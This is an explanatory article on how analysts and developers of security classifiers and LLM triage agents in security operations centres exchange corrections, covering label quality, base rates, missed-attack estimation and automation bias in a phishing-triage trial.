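# Feedback between the operators and developers of AI classifiers in security teams

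## Who operates and who builds a security classifier

A security classifier is software that sorts events, emails, people or objects by whether they deserve a security team's attention. Its operators act on its output, for instance by investigating what it flags. Its developers build, tune and maintain it, either in the same organisation or at an outside vendor. Operators see many of the classifier's mistakes because they look into the cases it flags, but usually only developers can change it. So operators have to send corrections to developers, and developers have to tell operators about changes.

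*Don't dam upstream* (2017), by Yanek Korff of the security vendor Expel, describes a federal security operations centre (SOC) where analysts' corrections never reached the separate team that handled detection. For security reasons, the two teams could not talk to each other. Korff heard this from a candidate for an analyst's job who had worked there. Every week the candidate met the same false alarms he had flagged the week before, and over time this left him feeling helpless, bored and finally burnt out. Korff did not hire him, because feedback in Korff's own SOC was also broken at the time. The story is second-hand and comes from a company that sells security services, and Korff does not name the centre. As a single anecdote, it cannot show how common this kind of separation is.

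### Inside a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. According to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the US non-profit MITRE, there are thousands of SOCs and no two are organised in exactly the same way. The guide lists triage, analysis and response as one SOC function and tools, architecture and engineering as another. Most operators work in the first and most developers in the second.

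*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, describes the usual roles in a security team. Security analysts monitor networks and computers and investigate alerts, which a detection system raises when it flags something as possibly malicious. Security engineers maintain the technical infrastructure, including the detection systems. Those who write and tune the rules or models that raise alerts are called detection engineers. Red teams attack their own organisation to find blind spots, and a manager or chief information security officer oversees all of this work. Analysts often work in tiers. Tier 1 takes the first look at each alert, Tier 2 investigates what Tier 1 passes on, and Tier 3 does forensic work and searches for attackers that no alert has revealed.

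Every alert starts with an event, such as a login, a network connection or a program starting up. A trained classifier scores the event, and the system raises an alert if the score is above a set threshold. A handwritten rule needs no score, since an event either matches it or does not. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects alerts and logs so that analysts can search them. An analyst first triages an alert, either closing it or passing it on for investigation. The investigation ends in a verdict, such as benign or malicious, and a malicious verdict leads to a response, for instance locking an account or disconnecting a machine from the network.

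An intrusion at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois shows the path in practice. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the intrusion from the SOC's records. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it. The attacker then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, noisier activity that set off more than a thousand alerts. Analysts blocked access to the server, confirmed that the download was malicious and suspended related machines. A forensic investigation followed in December. The alerts that named the server came after the break-in had succeeded, so the analysts had to recognise a compromise and contain it.

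### Rules, trained classifiers and language-model agents

Three kinds of system now do the flagging and sorting, and they differ in what a developer can do with an operator's complaint.

The oldest kind of security classifier is the handwritten rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reproduces a typical one from a public collection. It raises an alert when someone uses the Windows program certutil to encode a file, because attackers do this to smuggle data out. Administrators sometimes do the same for legitimate reasons. When a rule raises too many alerts on legitimate activity, its maintainer commonly adds an exclusion, a line that exempts a particular circumstance. Another rule in the collection raised an alert when someone deleted important scheduled tasks. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus delete and recreate such tasks, so each upgrade raised an alert.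 In December 2022 a maintainer exempted machine accounts from the rule and explained why in a comment beside the change.

A trained classifier has no such line to edit. Practitioners interviewed by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* said that people write the patterns in a rule, while a machine-learning tool learns its patterns from data. Some classifiers raise alerts from raw events, and others screen alerts that rules or other tools have already raised. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that developers commonly train the screening classifiers on analysts' past triage decisions. The operator's verdict then becomes a label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce. To correct a false alarm, the developer can retrain the model,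 move its threshold or build an exception around it, and the first two will usually change the outcome for other events too.

Triage agents built on large language models (LLMs) appeared in SOCs and research papers in 2025 and 2026. An agent receives one alert, chooses which records to look up in the SIEM, and then closes the alert or escalates it to a person. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising such an agent on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. The five missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Four of them closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches had returned no records, although an empty search only means that one query found nothing. The paper's own design, in which separate agents challenge and judge each proposed decision, missed 3.1%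 of the attack alerts but sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. These results come from one replayed four-day scenario, and just two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the low miss rate may not hold for quieter attacks.

An agent of this kind takes over part of the operator's job. If it wrongly closes an alert, operators may never see the case, so nobody reports the mistake. That may be one reason why a majority of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed preferred assistance with triage to automation. Yet one large company in their sample already used an LLM-based application to handle some alerts, such as those for an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

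Much of the field evidence on feedback concerns rules. Security staff interviewed for *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) most often said they reduced false alarms and misses by reconfiguring their tools by hand, mainly by tuning rules. The alerts from the supercomputing centre came from a rule engine that the SOC had customised. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing better network rules, takes up the complaint that machine learning in SOCs is an "end of pipe" solution that filters the excess alerts rules have already produced. There is less evidence from working SOCs on learned systems. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found that only a small subset tested a system in production or in the field.

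Much still carries over, because many false alarms come from missing local knowledge, whatever kind of system raises them. For example, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give a backup process as a standard reason for adding an exclusion to a rule. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that an LLM kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. With either system, someone who knows the backup schedule has to tell someone who can change the tool.

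Interviewees told Mink and colleagues that rules, too, are hard to interpret when they are complex or when the analyst reading them did not write them. The evidence on rules applies least well to repairing classifiers. An engineer can read a rule's exclusion and work out which events it exempts, but the side effects of retraining a classifier show up only in tests or in use.

### Counting the errors

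A false positive is a benign case that the classifier flags as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious case that it does not flag. Suppose an organisation records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious events and flags 0.1% of the benign ones. A day's results then look like this, with the false positives rounded:

| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
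|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious cases that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious: 90 of 1,090, or about 8%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious before any classifier looks at them, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. If b stands for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of benign events flagged, then

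precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Because the base rate is so small, precision depends much more on the false positive rate, f, than on recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting f to a tenth, 0.01%, would raise it to about 47%. If attacks became ten times rarer and the classifier stayed the same, precision would fall below 1%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because this classifier is right about 99.9% of events and a program that never raised an alert would be right about 99.99%.

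Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion appeared in ten records. If a detector flagged 0.1% of the benign records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. To make two-thirds of its alarms real, it could flag at most about one benign record in 100,000. Axelsson called his assumed inputs subjective, but the same arithmetic applies to a rule, a trained classifier or an LLM.

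It also explains why developers and operators can disagree about the same tool and both be right. A developer who tests the classifier in the example finds that it wrongly flags one benign event in a thousand. An analyst who works through its alerts finds that about 92 in every 100 are false. People call both figures the "false-positive rate", so an analyst's complaint that the rate is too high will make little sense to a developer who is thinking of the first figure.

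Real alert queues can be far worse than the example. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, for a SOC of nine people, and could link about 0.01% of them to successful attacks. Most of the rest were not plain errors. At least 27% of the alerts recorded real attempts that failed, and another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched what it was written to match but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. The system's precision is therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as malicious, and at least 27% if failed attempts also count. An operator who closes a benign trigger as a "false positive" may leave the developer looking for a fault in a rule that worked as designed.

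### Feedback in both directions

Operators can report to developers individual false positives, patterns among them, and attacks that the classifier missed but that were discovered another way. They can also pass on facts about the organisation, such as when backups run. Developers send back fixes, such as an exclusion, a new threshold or a retrained model. They should also warn operators about attacks that the classifier handles badly and tell them about new versions that may behave differently. An analyst who does not hear about a fix may keep dismissing alerts that have become worth reading.

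Korff does not think that telling people to add a feedback loop solves the problem. Korff writes that many SOC analysts lack the experience to guide detection work, and that those who have it typically no longer work shifts there and may have forgotten how frustrating the alerts can be. Developers are also short of time. Thurner and colleagues note that repetitive rule tuning already keeps security engineers from larger tasks. Complaints may be more likely to be taken seriously if they include a cost. One analyst in *How do information security workers use host data?* proposed converting the hours people spend on each tool's false positives into dollars and adding up the total for that tool.

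How easily operators and developers can exchange either kind of message depends on whether they share a team or an employer. In the first arrangement, they are separate teams in one organisation, as at the federal SOC, though probably few such teams are as isolated from each other as those were. In the second, a combined team, analysts and detection engineers work together, or the same people investigate alerts and write the detections, so a correction may need only a conversation. In the third, a vendor builds the classifier and its customers' analysts act on the alerts.

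Managed detection and response (MDR) is a variant of the vendor arrangement in which the outside company's analysts also handle the customer's alerts. Operators and developers may then share an employer, but the people who know when the backups run work for the customer. Ten of the 25 practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues worked in managed SOCs, which outside companies run. When the customer's own analysts use a bought model, they often cannot adjust it. According to an undated article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the vendor may set the threshold that turns a model's probability into a yes or a no, and customers usually cannot change it.

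## How an analyst's verdict becomes a training label

Even a developer who is free to change a model depends on what operators write down about its alerts. Analysts mostly write to close a case and move on to the next. By the time a developer turns their verdicts into labels, much of what the analysts knew has been lost.

### One alert on its way to a dataset

Suppose a machine in a university's chemistry department contacts hundreds of other machines in turn. A classifier gives this traffic a score of 0.91, and the system raises an alert for network scanning. The analyst on shift writes to the machine's administrator, who explains that it checks the network for vulnerabilities on the first Monday of every month, which nobody had told the SOC.

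The analyst can now close the ticket, the SOC's record of the case. The ticketing system prompts for a closure code from a fixed list, here "true positive", "false positive" or "duplicate". The analyst picks "false positive", types "chem scanner, ok per admin" into the comment box and opens the next alert.

Three months later, a developer exports the closed tickets to retrain the classifier. The export script turns every "true positive" into a 1 and every "false positive" into a 0. It leaves out the comments, because the training program only takes numbers. This reduces the alert to a row of network measurements with a 0 at the end.

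Each step lost information. The closure code could not record that the machine really was scanning. The comment did not say who the administrator was, or that the explanation covered only one day a month. The export then removed the comment, which was the only sign that anyone had permitted the scan. From this row and others like it, the classifier may learn that scanning from inside the network is harmless, but the intruder at the supercomputing centre also scanned other machines from a server inside the network.

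Researchers build triage systems on labels of this kind. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) labels alerts from a large company's SOC with the analysts' daily decisions to dismiss or escalate them. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, which imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. Wei and colleagues warn that purely statistical models of past decisions can fail on unfamiliar patterns and need a long, well-maintained history.

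An analyst's decision can also be wrong. Ndichu and colleagues therefore use y for what an alert really was and ŷ for what the analyst called it. A ticketing system stores only ŷ. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 alerts come from real attacks, and analysts recognise 45 but close the other five as false positives. If a model copies every decision, a developer who tests it against the tickets will measure a recall of 45 out of 45, or 100%. Its real recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%, but the developer cannot see this from the dataset because it labels the five missed attacks as false positives.

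Some information disappears before the analyst opens the ticket. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring tool merged many scanning alerts from one source into a single summary that did not list the machines scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 7.5 million of 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from the centre's connection logs, but the centre deletes those logs after two years to save space. A developer who wants to recheck an older verdict may therefore have no way to reconstruct what happened.

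### What "false positive" can mean

The analyst in the example chose "false positive" for an alert that was factually correct. Real analysts do this too. Yang and colleagues recount earlier interviews in which 18 SOC staff complained about the number of alerts but were surprisingly unconcerned about false positives. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) offers an explanation. The 20 practitioners surveyed confirmed that their tools had high false-positive rates, and in a qualitative study with 21, practitioners attributed most of these false positives to benign triggers. For instance, a tool may correctly report a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it.

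These were practitioners' impressions, and the researchers did not count alerts. Yang and colleagues did, and their figures are consistent with those impressions. They attributed 76% of 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 to benign triggers or attacks. If they sorted the alerts correctly, at most about a quarter were outright mistakes by the detection system. The data came from one research centre with an unusually open network, so other SOCs may see a different mix.

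A developer needs to know which kind of "false positive" an analyst means, because each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes the detector is wrong. *Ruling the Unruly* examines a rule that looks for a particular user agent, the name a program gives when it contacts a website. Some malware used this name, but so did certain harmless applications. The developer could match on something closer to the malicious behaviour, at the risk of missing some variants, or write an exception that recognises the harmless software by another detail of its requests. The rule produces false alarms only on networks where people use those applications, so the developer cannot reproduce the problem if an analyst reports "false positive" without naming the application.

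In other cases the detector is right, but the activity is authorised. The benign triggers at the supercomputing centre included 2.7 million alerts set off by outside companies that the SOC had brought in to test its security. Another 1.4 million concerned partner organisations' websites hosted on the centre's own machines, and about 195,000 came from planned internal scans. Retraining a model to classify scanning as benign would not help with any of these. These cases require an up-to-date list of who may do what, with an end date for the testers. A further 2.5 million alerts were unrelated to attacks and mostly came from logging failures, which someone had to fix.

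Such lists are hard to keep. Two SOC analysts helped the researchers go through the alerts by category, but they still found 384 internal addresses whose scanning they could not immediately explain. Some belonged to scanners that other departments had set up without properly telling the SOC. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test its blocking system and never documented.

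Finally, the attack may be real but harmless, like a password-guessing attempt that fails. Yang and colleagues argue that neither "benign" nor "malicious" suits these cases. Labelling failed attacks as benign teaches the model to ignore attackers' behaviour, while labelling them as malicious may make it raise still more alerts that nobody needs to act on. Removing them from the training data does not solve the problem either, because someone would then have to remove them from the live traffic too. The paper recommends separate categories for successful attacks, failed attacks and benign triggers.

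Inferring the label from what the SOC did is also risky. The centre's system automatically blocked the source of 44.9% of all alerts, but 17.5% of all alerts were benign triggers whose source was blocked. A developer who labelled every blocked alert "malicious" would have been wrong about at least 39% of them.

In a company blog post, *What Framing Security Alerts as a Binary True or False Positive is Costing You*, Magonia blames the two-way choice for persistent arguments in SOCs over what counts as a true positive. It also argues that the resulting figures conflate how well a rule works with the situation in which it fires. Asking first whether the activity matched what the detector looks for, and then whether it mattered to the organisation, would separate the two. For the chemistry department's scan, the first answer is yes and the second is no.

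The totals also depend on which cases get a verdict. *Ruling the Rules* studied a ruleset that produced more than 62 million alerts and 150,000 investigations at client organisations. Analysts labelled 16% of the investigated incidents as false positives, but this low figure covers only the 1.2% of alerts that had seemed worth a closer look. Another 9% of the incidents carried significant risk. The remaining three-quarters fell between a false positive and a serious threat, and a dataset with only two labels has no category for them.

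### Why SOCs switch noisy rules off

Even a precise report does not guarantee that anyone will repair the detector. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people at nine organisations between June 2020 and March 2022 about rules for network intrusion detection, which compare traffic with known patterns. All 17 had a mandate to write or change rules. Seven worked for the same security company, and most of the other ten held senior posts, so the study provides less evidence about the junior analysts who close most alerts.

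Who changes a rule depends on where it came from. Some analysts rewrite their SOC's own rules when the alerts are too noisy. In companies that monitor other organisations' networks, the rule writers may work outside the SOC, close to the people who study new attacks. Vendors such as Proofpoint and Cisco sell collections of tens of thousands of rules, and customers have no say in how the vendors write them.

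SOCs mostly switch off rules from these outside collections. A customer can edit such a rule, but the vendor's next update undoes the edit. Interviewees also thought it would cost far too much to tune noisy rules one at a time. Disabling a rule is quick, but the SOC then misses any real attacks the rule would have caught.

One vendor added a rule that raised an alert for any use of SMB1, an outdated way of sharing files that attackers can exploit. Many companies still used SMB1 for ordinary work, and when the rule reached one SOC's live system, "it broke everything", as an interviewee put it. A thousand alerts closed as "false positive" would have shown only that the rule was unpopular, but the vendor needed to know that legitimate SMB1 traffic was still common.

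Rule writers do get feedback on alert volume. All 17 interviewees judged a rule by how many alerts it raised and 16 by its false positives, while only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Vermeer and colleagues found that feedback from detection to rule development was very limited and often came only after many false alarms. One company tested new rules on several of its biggest customers' networks and assumed that a rule that raised no alerts was probably well written, although a rule that could never match anything because of a typing error would also raise none.

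*How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) also states that SOCs commonly disable outside rules and rarely rebuild them after reports of false positives, but it cites *Alert Alchemy* for this, so it is not independent confirmation. In the paper's own experiment, 60 workshop participants, most of them students, wrote rules for four attack scenarios and could check them against a few samples of malicious and benign traffic. They had difficulty writing rules that also worked on samples they had not seen. An analyst who saves the traffic behind a false alarm gives the rule writer another sample to test against, while an analyst who records only a closure code does not.

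Rebuilding every noisy rule would not be sensible. Vermeer and colleagues point out that nobody has time to write an exception for every odd case, and that some SOCs tolerate benign triggers because the rule still covers a real threat. An exception also has to meet a higher standard than a closure. Closing an alert settles a single case, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that narrowing a rule changes it permanently. The noise does tend to come from a few rules, however. In *Ruling the Rules*, 0.5% of the rules caused more than 80% of the alerts and incidents, so detailed feedback on a small number of rules could reduce much of the noise.

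### When analysts disagree

Two analysts may give the same alert different verdicts because one of them made a mistake, or because they agree about the facts but differ over what deserves a response. In *Alert Alchemy*, a member of an incident response team thought false negatives were the worst errors and false positives "not that bad". Most of the other participants, who were responsible for running a SOC, worried more about false positives. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the job, since a missed attack soon becomes the response team's problem. The two groups would probably also close borderline alerts differently.

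Chen and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of differing operating standards, not as noise in the labels. They argue that analysts who work in different contexts can legitimately reach different verdicts on the same alert. The standard can also change over time. Analysts may be right to escalate contact with a malicious address in March and to dismiss it in May if the organisation started blocking the address in between.

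REFINE writes the analysts' way of judging alerts into instructions for a language-model agent and revises those instructions based on recent verdicts. When similar alerts have received opposite verdicts, the model that revises the instructions has to look for a circumstance that distinguishes the alerts and add it as a condition. In the chemistry example, that circumstance might be the date. A developer who saw the disagreement only as noise might instead keep the majority's verdict and discard the others.

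This only works if such a circumstance existed and somebody recorded it. If one analyst was just wrong, the search for a reason could turn the mistake into an instruction. REFINE's test results don't show whether this happens, because they measure recall against the analysts' own verdicts. An attack that the analysts dismissed counts as benign, and an agent that also dismisses it is scored as correct.

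The paper also accepts that analysts may reasonably differ, yet aims to merge their habits into one standard for the whole organisation. Somebody then has to choose between the analysts' standards, which looks more like a decision for the SOC's manager than for a developer. To find out why analysts differ, a SOC can give two of them the same sample of alerts separately and ask them to explain the verdicts on which they disagree. More evidence may settle a disagreement about facts, but retraining won't settle one about what the SOC should tolerate.

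### Reasons in free text

Hospitals have a similar problem with automatic alerts in electronic patient records. A doctor can override an alert and type a comment explaining why. Aaron and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky Comments*, examined whether these comments could reveal malfunctioning alerts. They took the 120 alert rules in their own health system that had at least ten override comments each, and read a sample of the comments for every rule. They judged that 62 of the rules (52%) were broken, 13 could be improved, and 45 worked properly.

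The researchers then tried to find the broken rules automatically. When they ranked the rules by number of comments, only eight of the top 20 were broken, slightly fewer than expected from picking 20 at random. Ranking the rules using a list of words typical of irritated comments put 16 broken rules in the top 20, and a simple text classifier trained on a sample of the comments found 17.

The 52% does not apply to all alert rules, since the study left out those with few comments. The same word list might not work in a SOC, where a comment such as "chem scanner, ok per admin" contains no irritation. Still, the comparison matters for security teams, because rule writers there usually hear little about a rule beyond how many alerts it has raised. Searching the closing comments for phrases such as "known scanner" or "same as last week" would take a developer little effort and would recover some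 of the information that the export script in the example removed.

### A record that a developer can use

The chemistry department's alert would be much more useful to a developer in this form:

| Field | Entry for this alert | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Scan confirmed; no threat | Keep the detection separate from its importance |
| Cause | Authorised: monthly vulnerability check, this machine only, first Monday | Choose an exception over retraining |
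| Evidence | Administrator's message; saved sample of the traffic | Check the verdict and test a repair |
| Confidence | High for this date; other dates not checked | Decide how much weight to give the label |
| Model version | Version 4.2; score 0.91; threshold 0.80 | See whether a newer version still raises the alert |
| Did the analyst see the model's verdict first? | Yes, "likely malicious" | Avoid treating the label as an independent opinion |

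Software can fill in the model version, the score and what was on the analyst's screen, but the analyst has to supply the verdict, the cause and the confidence. The choices should include "undetermined". Yang and colleagues could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts they studied, even with help from the SOC's own analysts. An analyst who has to choose quickly between two codes will sometimes guess, and the guess is recorded in the dataset the same way as a confirmed finding.

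The last field matters because people may go along with a verdict already on the screen. If a developer then trains the next version on their answers, the model partly learns from its own earlier output. A SOC can get more independent labels by hiding the model's verdict for a random sample of alerts until the analyst has recorded an opinion.

No SOC could complete the whole record for tens of thousands of alerts a day. A SOC could ask analysts to complete it only for alerts from the noisiest detectors, plus a small random sample of the others. One complete record would be enough for the chemistry department's machine. The developer could keep the scan labeled as a scan in the training data and add an exception for that machine on the first Monday of each month.

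## Attacks the classifier misses, and how a team can find them

The record proposed for the chemistry department's scan was possible only because the classifier raised an alert. If the scan had scored 0.50 instead of 0.91, no analyst would have written to the administrator and no developer would have received a label. Developers also get no label from an operator when a triage model closes an alert before anyone reads it. Because operators examine what the system flags, and nobody counts the attacks it misses, their verdicts let a developer measure precision but provide very little information about recall.

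### Labels only for the cases someone examined

Machine-learning researchers call such labels selective because they exist only for cases someone chose to examine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalizing the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that their main example was bail, where a court wants to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial. If a judge detains someone, nobody can learn whether that person would have appeared, so the records contain outcomes only for people judges released.

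A security team is better placed than the court to learn the outcomes it didn't observe. Detention prevents the outcome from happening, but an analyst can open an unreviewed email and find out whether it is malicious, as long as the evidence still exists.

In medicine, a closely related problem is called verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy or another definitive test for patients whose screening result was abnormal, but rarely for the others. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients screened for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan appears to detect 91%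 of cancers and to clear 58% of healthy people. After correcting for the missing biopsies, the figures are 57% and 91%.

Researchers can easily overlook this bias in their own data. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980.

### Estimating recall from a sample of closures

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that a SOC can apply with simple arithmetic. Suppose a triage model handles 1,000 alerts, escalating 100 and closing the other 900. Analysts confirm that 60 of the escalated alerts are attacks. The team then picks 100 of the closed alerts at random and gives them to analysts who cannot see the model's verdict, and these analysts find two attacks.

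It would be wrong to conclude that the model caught 60 of 62 attacks, or 97%. The team reviewed only one in nine closures, so each attack it found there stands for nine. The correction scales up both groups:

recall = E × (a / e) / [E × (a / e) + C × (m / c)]

Here the model escalated *E* alerts and closed *C*. Analysts found *a* attacks in the *e* escalated alerts they examined, and *m* attacks in the *c* closed alerts they examined. In the example, the 900 closed alerts contain an estimated 900 × 2/100 = 18 attacks, so recall is 60 / (60 + 18), or about 77%.

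That estimate depends heavily on a handful of cases:

| Attacks found in 100 closures | Estimated attacks among all 900 | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 87% |
| 2 | 18 | 77% |
| 3 | 27 | 69% |
| 5 | 45 | 57% |

For two attacks in 100 closures, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7.0%. So anywhere from 2 to 63 of the 900 closures could be attacks, and recall could be anywhere from 49% to 96%. If the team reviewed ten such batches and found 20 attacks in 1,000 closures, the range for recall would narrow to about 68% to 84%, provided that neither the model nor the attacks had changed in the meantime.

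Cronin and Vickers tested how inaccurate the correction is when few misses are known. They simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients in which about a tenth had the definitive test, and measured how well the screening test ranked sick patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true value was 0.750, but the corrected estimate ranged from 0.550 to 0.852 in five repetitions. Over 2,000 repetitions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 77% of the time.

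They also recalculated published results. One study of a test for cervical cancer had reported a corrected sensitivity, the medical term for recall, of 100% because it found no false negatives. A single false negative would have cut that figure to 70%. In a heart-scan study with 32 false negatives, changing that number to 25 or 40 moved the estimate of 65% by only three points. A SOC that wants a stable estimate of recall should therefore plan its review around the number of misses it expects to find, since even a large sample is weak evidence if it turns up only one missed attack.

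The correction also assumes that nothing except the model's verdict influenced which alerts people examined. Random selection satisfies this assumption. Closures that analysts reopened on a hunch violate it, because analysts tend to pick the suspicious ones, and scaling up from those would overstate the number of misses.

Finally, the 77% covers only attacks that had raised an alert. Random review is a poor way to find the rest. In the earlier example of a million events a day, ten attacks were among the 998,910 unflagged events, so a team would have to examine about 100,000 of them to expect to find one.

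### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

Analysts who review a closed case may still miss the model's error if they have already seen its verdict. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured how analysts responded to an AI agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

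The trial involved 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The 52 analysts in the control group received them in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email, and the emails it called malicious came first. The 59 in the "Blind" group received the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had sorted them. Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing, and reports that excluding them did not change the qualitative results.

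The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono planted some. To make a false negative, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to non-malicious and attached a generic explanation that fitted the email. Every analyst's queue contained one planted false negative and one false positive. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its non-malicious verdicts were correct, which matched the queues he had built. Analysts were paid for speed and accuracy, and earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email.

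| Agent's verdict | Analysts' response | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Also judged it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, planted error | Wrongly judged it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Non-malicious, correct | Also judged it non-malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Non-malicious, planted error | Wrongly judged it non-malicious | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of its planted false negatives, while the control group missed 17%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the verdict may not explain all of it because the two groups also received their emails in a different order.

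The Aware group checked the agent's malicious verdicts rather than simply accepting them. They spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group and accepted the planted false positives only slightly more often. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on false negatives because each analyst saw only one planted false positive. Roughly calculated, the Aware group's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 13 percentage points below the control group's to 25 points above it.

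The analysts had reason to trust the agent's non-malicious verdicts, because Bono had told them how reliable those verdicts were. This trust made the Aware group much better at recognising harmless emails, about a third of which the control group wrongly flagged, but it made them do worse in the rare cases where the agent was wrong.

Microsoft's product closes every email that it judges non-malicious, so analysts never see it. Bono defends this practice, which he calls "resolve-benign", mainly because it saves time. With it, Aware analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and he attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue. The gain shrinks if the agent makes more mistakes or if malicious emails are more common. If the agent had 80% precision and recall and a fifth of the emails were malicious, analysts would find 3.1 times as many. When 30% of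 the emails are malicious, Bono's estimates range from 2.0 to 2.6 times as many. He adds that analysts usually agree with the agent's non-malicious verdicts, so having them check these emails would add little protection.

Bono also found no statistically significant loss of recall, but his result does not rule one out. The control group found 79% of the malicious emails, while analysts would find 70% if they reviewed only what an agent with 80% precision and recall flagged. Of 1,000 reported emails, about 120 of them malicious, they would catch 84 malicious emails instead of 95. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the difference shrank to four points. That could have been due to chance, but it is more than the three points he had suggested as an acceptable margin in his research question.

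Reviewing non-malicious verdicts can still catch attacks the classifier missed. Analysts who saw a wrong verdict caught 54% of the planted false negatives and the control group caught 83%, while a team that reviews no closures would catch none. These results support hiding the verdict from reviewers at least as strongly as they support abolishing the review. Bono's point about time is still a good argument against reviewing every closure, since only one of the 20 non-malicious verdicts in each queue was wrong. Reviewing a random sample would take far less time.

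When benign verdicts are closed unseen, operators can still correct false positives, but they learn of a false negative only if the attack comes to light in some other way. If the agent starts to miss more attacks, operators see only a shorter queue. If a developer trains the next version on the remaining verdicts, its training data will have the same gap. Microsoft has also made internal measurements on large random samples, and Bono chose the 80% figures because they were close to those measurements. A customer whose emails differ from Microsoft's would need a random sample of its own.

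### Agreement with analysts and accuracy

Vendors sometimes cite agreement with analysts as proof that a model is accurate. In 2026 the security software vendor Stellar Cyber announced results from 124 days of customer trials of its automatic triage. According to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, the company said the study covered 138,475 alerts, was independent, and was based on reports submitted by customers.

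High agreement, like high overall accuracy, is easy to achieve when attacks are rare. If three of every 1,000 alerts are attacks, a program that closes every alert will agree with a perfect analyst 99.7% of the time. Unlike that program, Stellar Cyber's software did escalate alerts. But the 0.3% of cases on which it disagreed with analysts could include a large share of the real attacks, and the announcement does not break those cases down.

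As in REFINE's tests, a mistake counts as a success if the analyst and the software both make it. Shared mistakes are more likely if the analyst sees the software's verdict first. In Microsoft's trial, the published figures imply that Aware analysts agreed with about 84% of the agent's non-malicious verdicts, compared with 63% in the control group, although the agent was equally accurate for both groups.

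Stellar Cyber's product manual, *Alert Auto Triage*, describes how analysts can review the software's verdict and evidence, then confirm or override the verdict. If the trials worked the same way, the 99.7% partly measures how often analysts left the software's verdict unchanged. The announcement does not specify whether analysts gave their own verdicts before seeing the software's.

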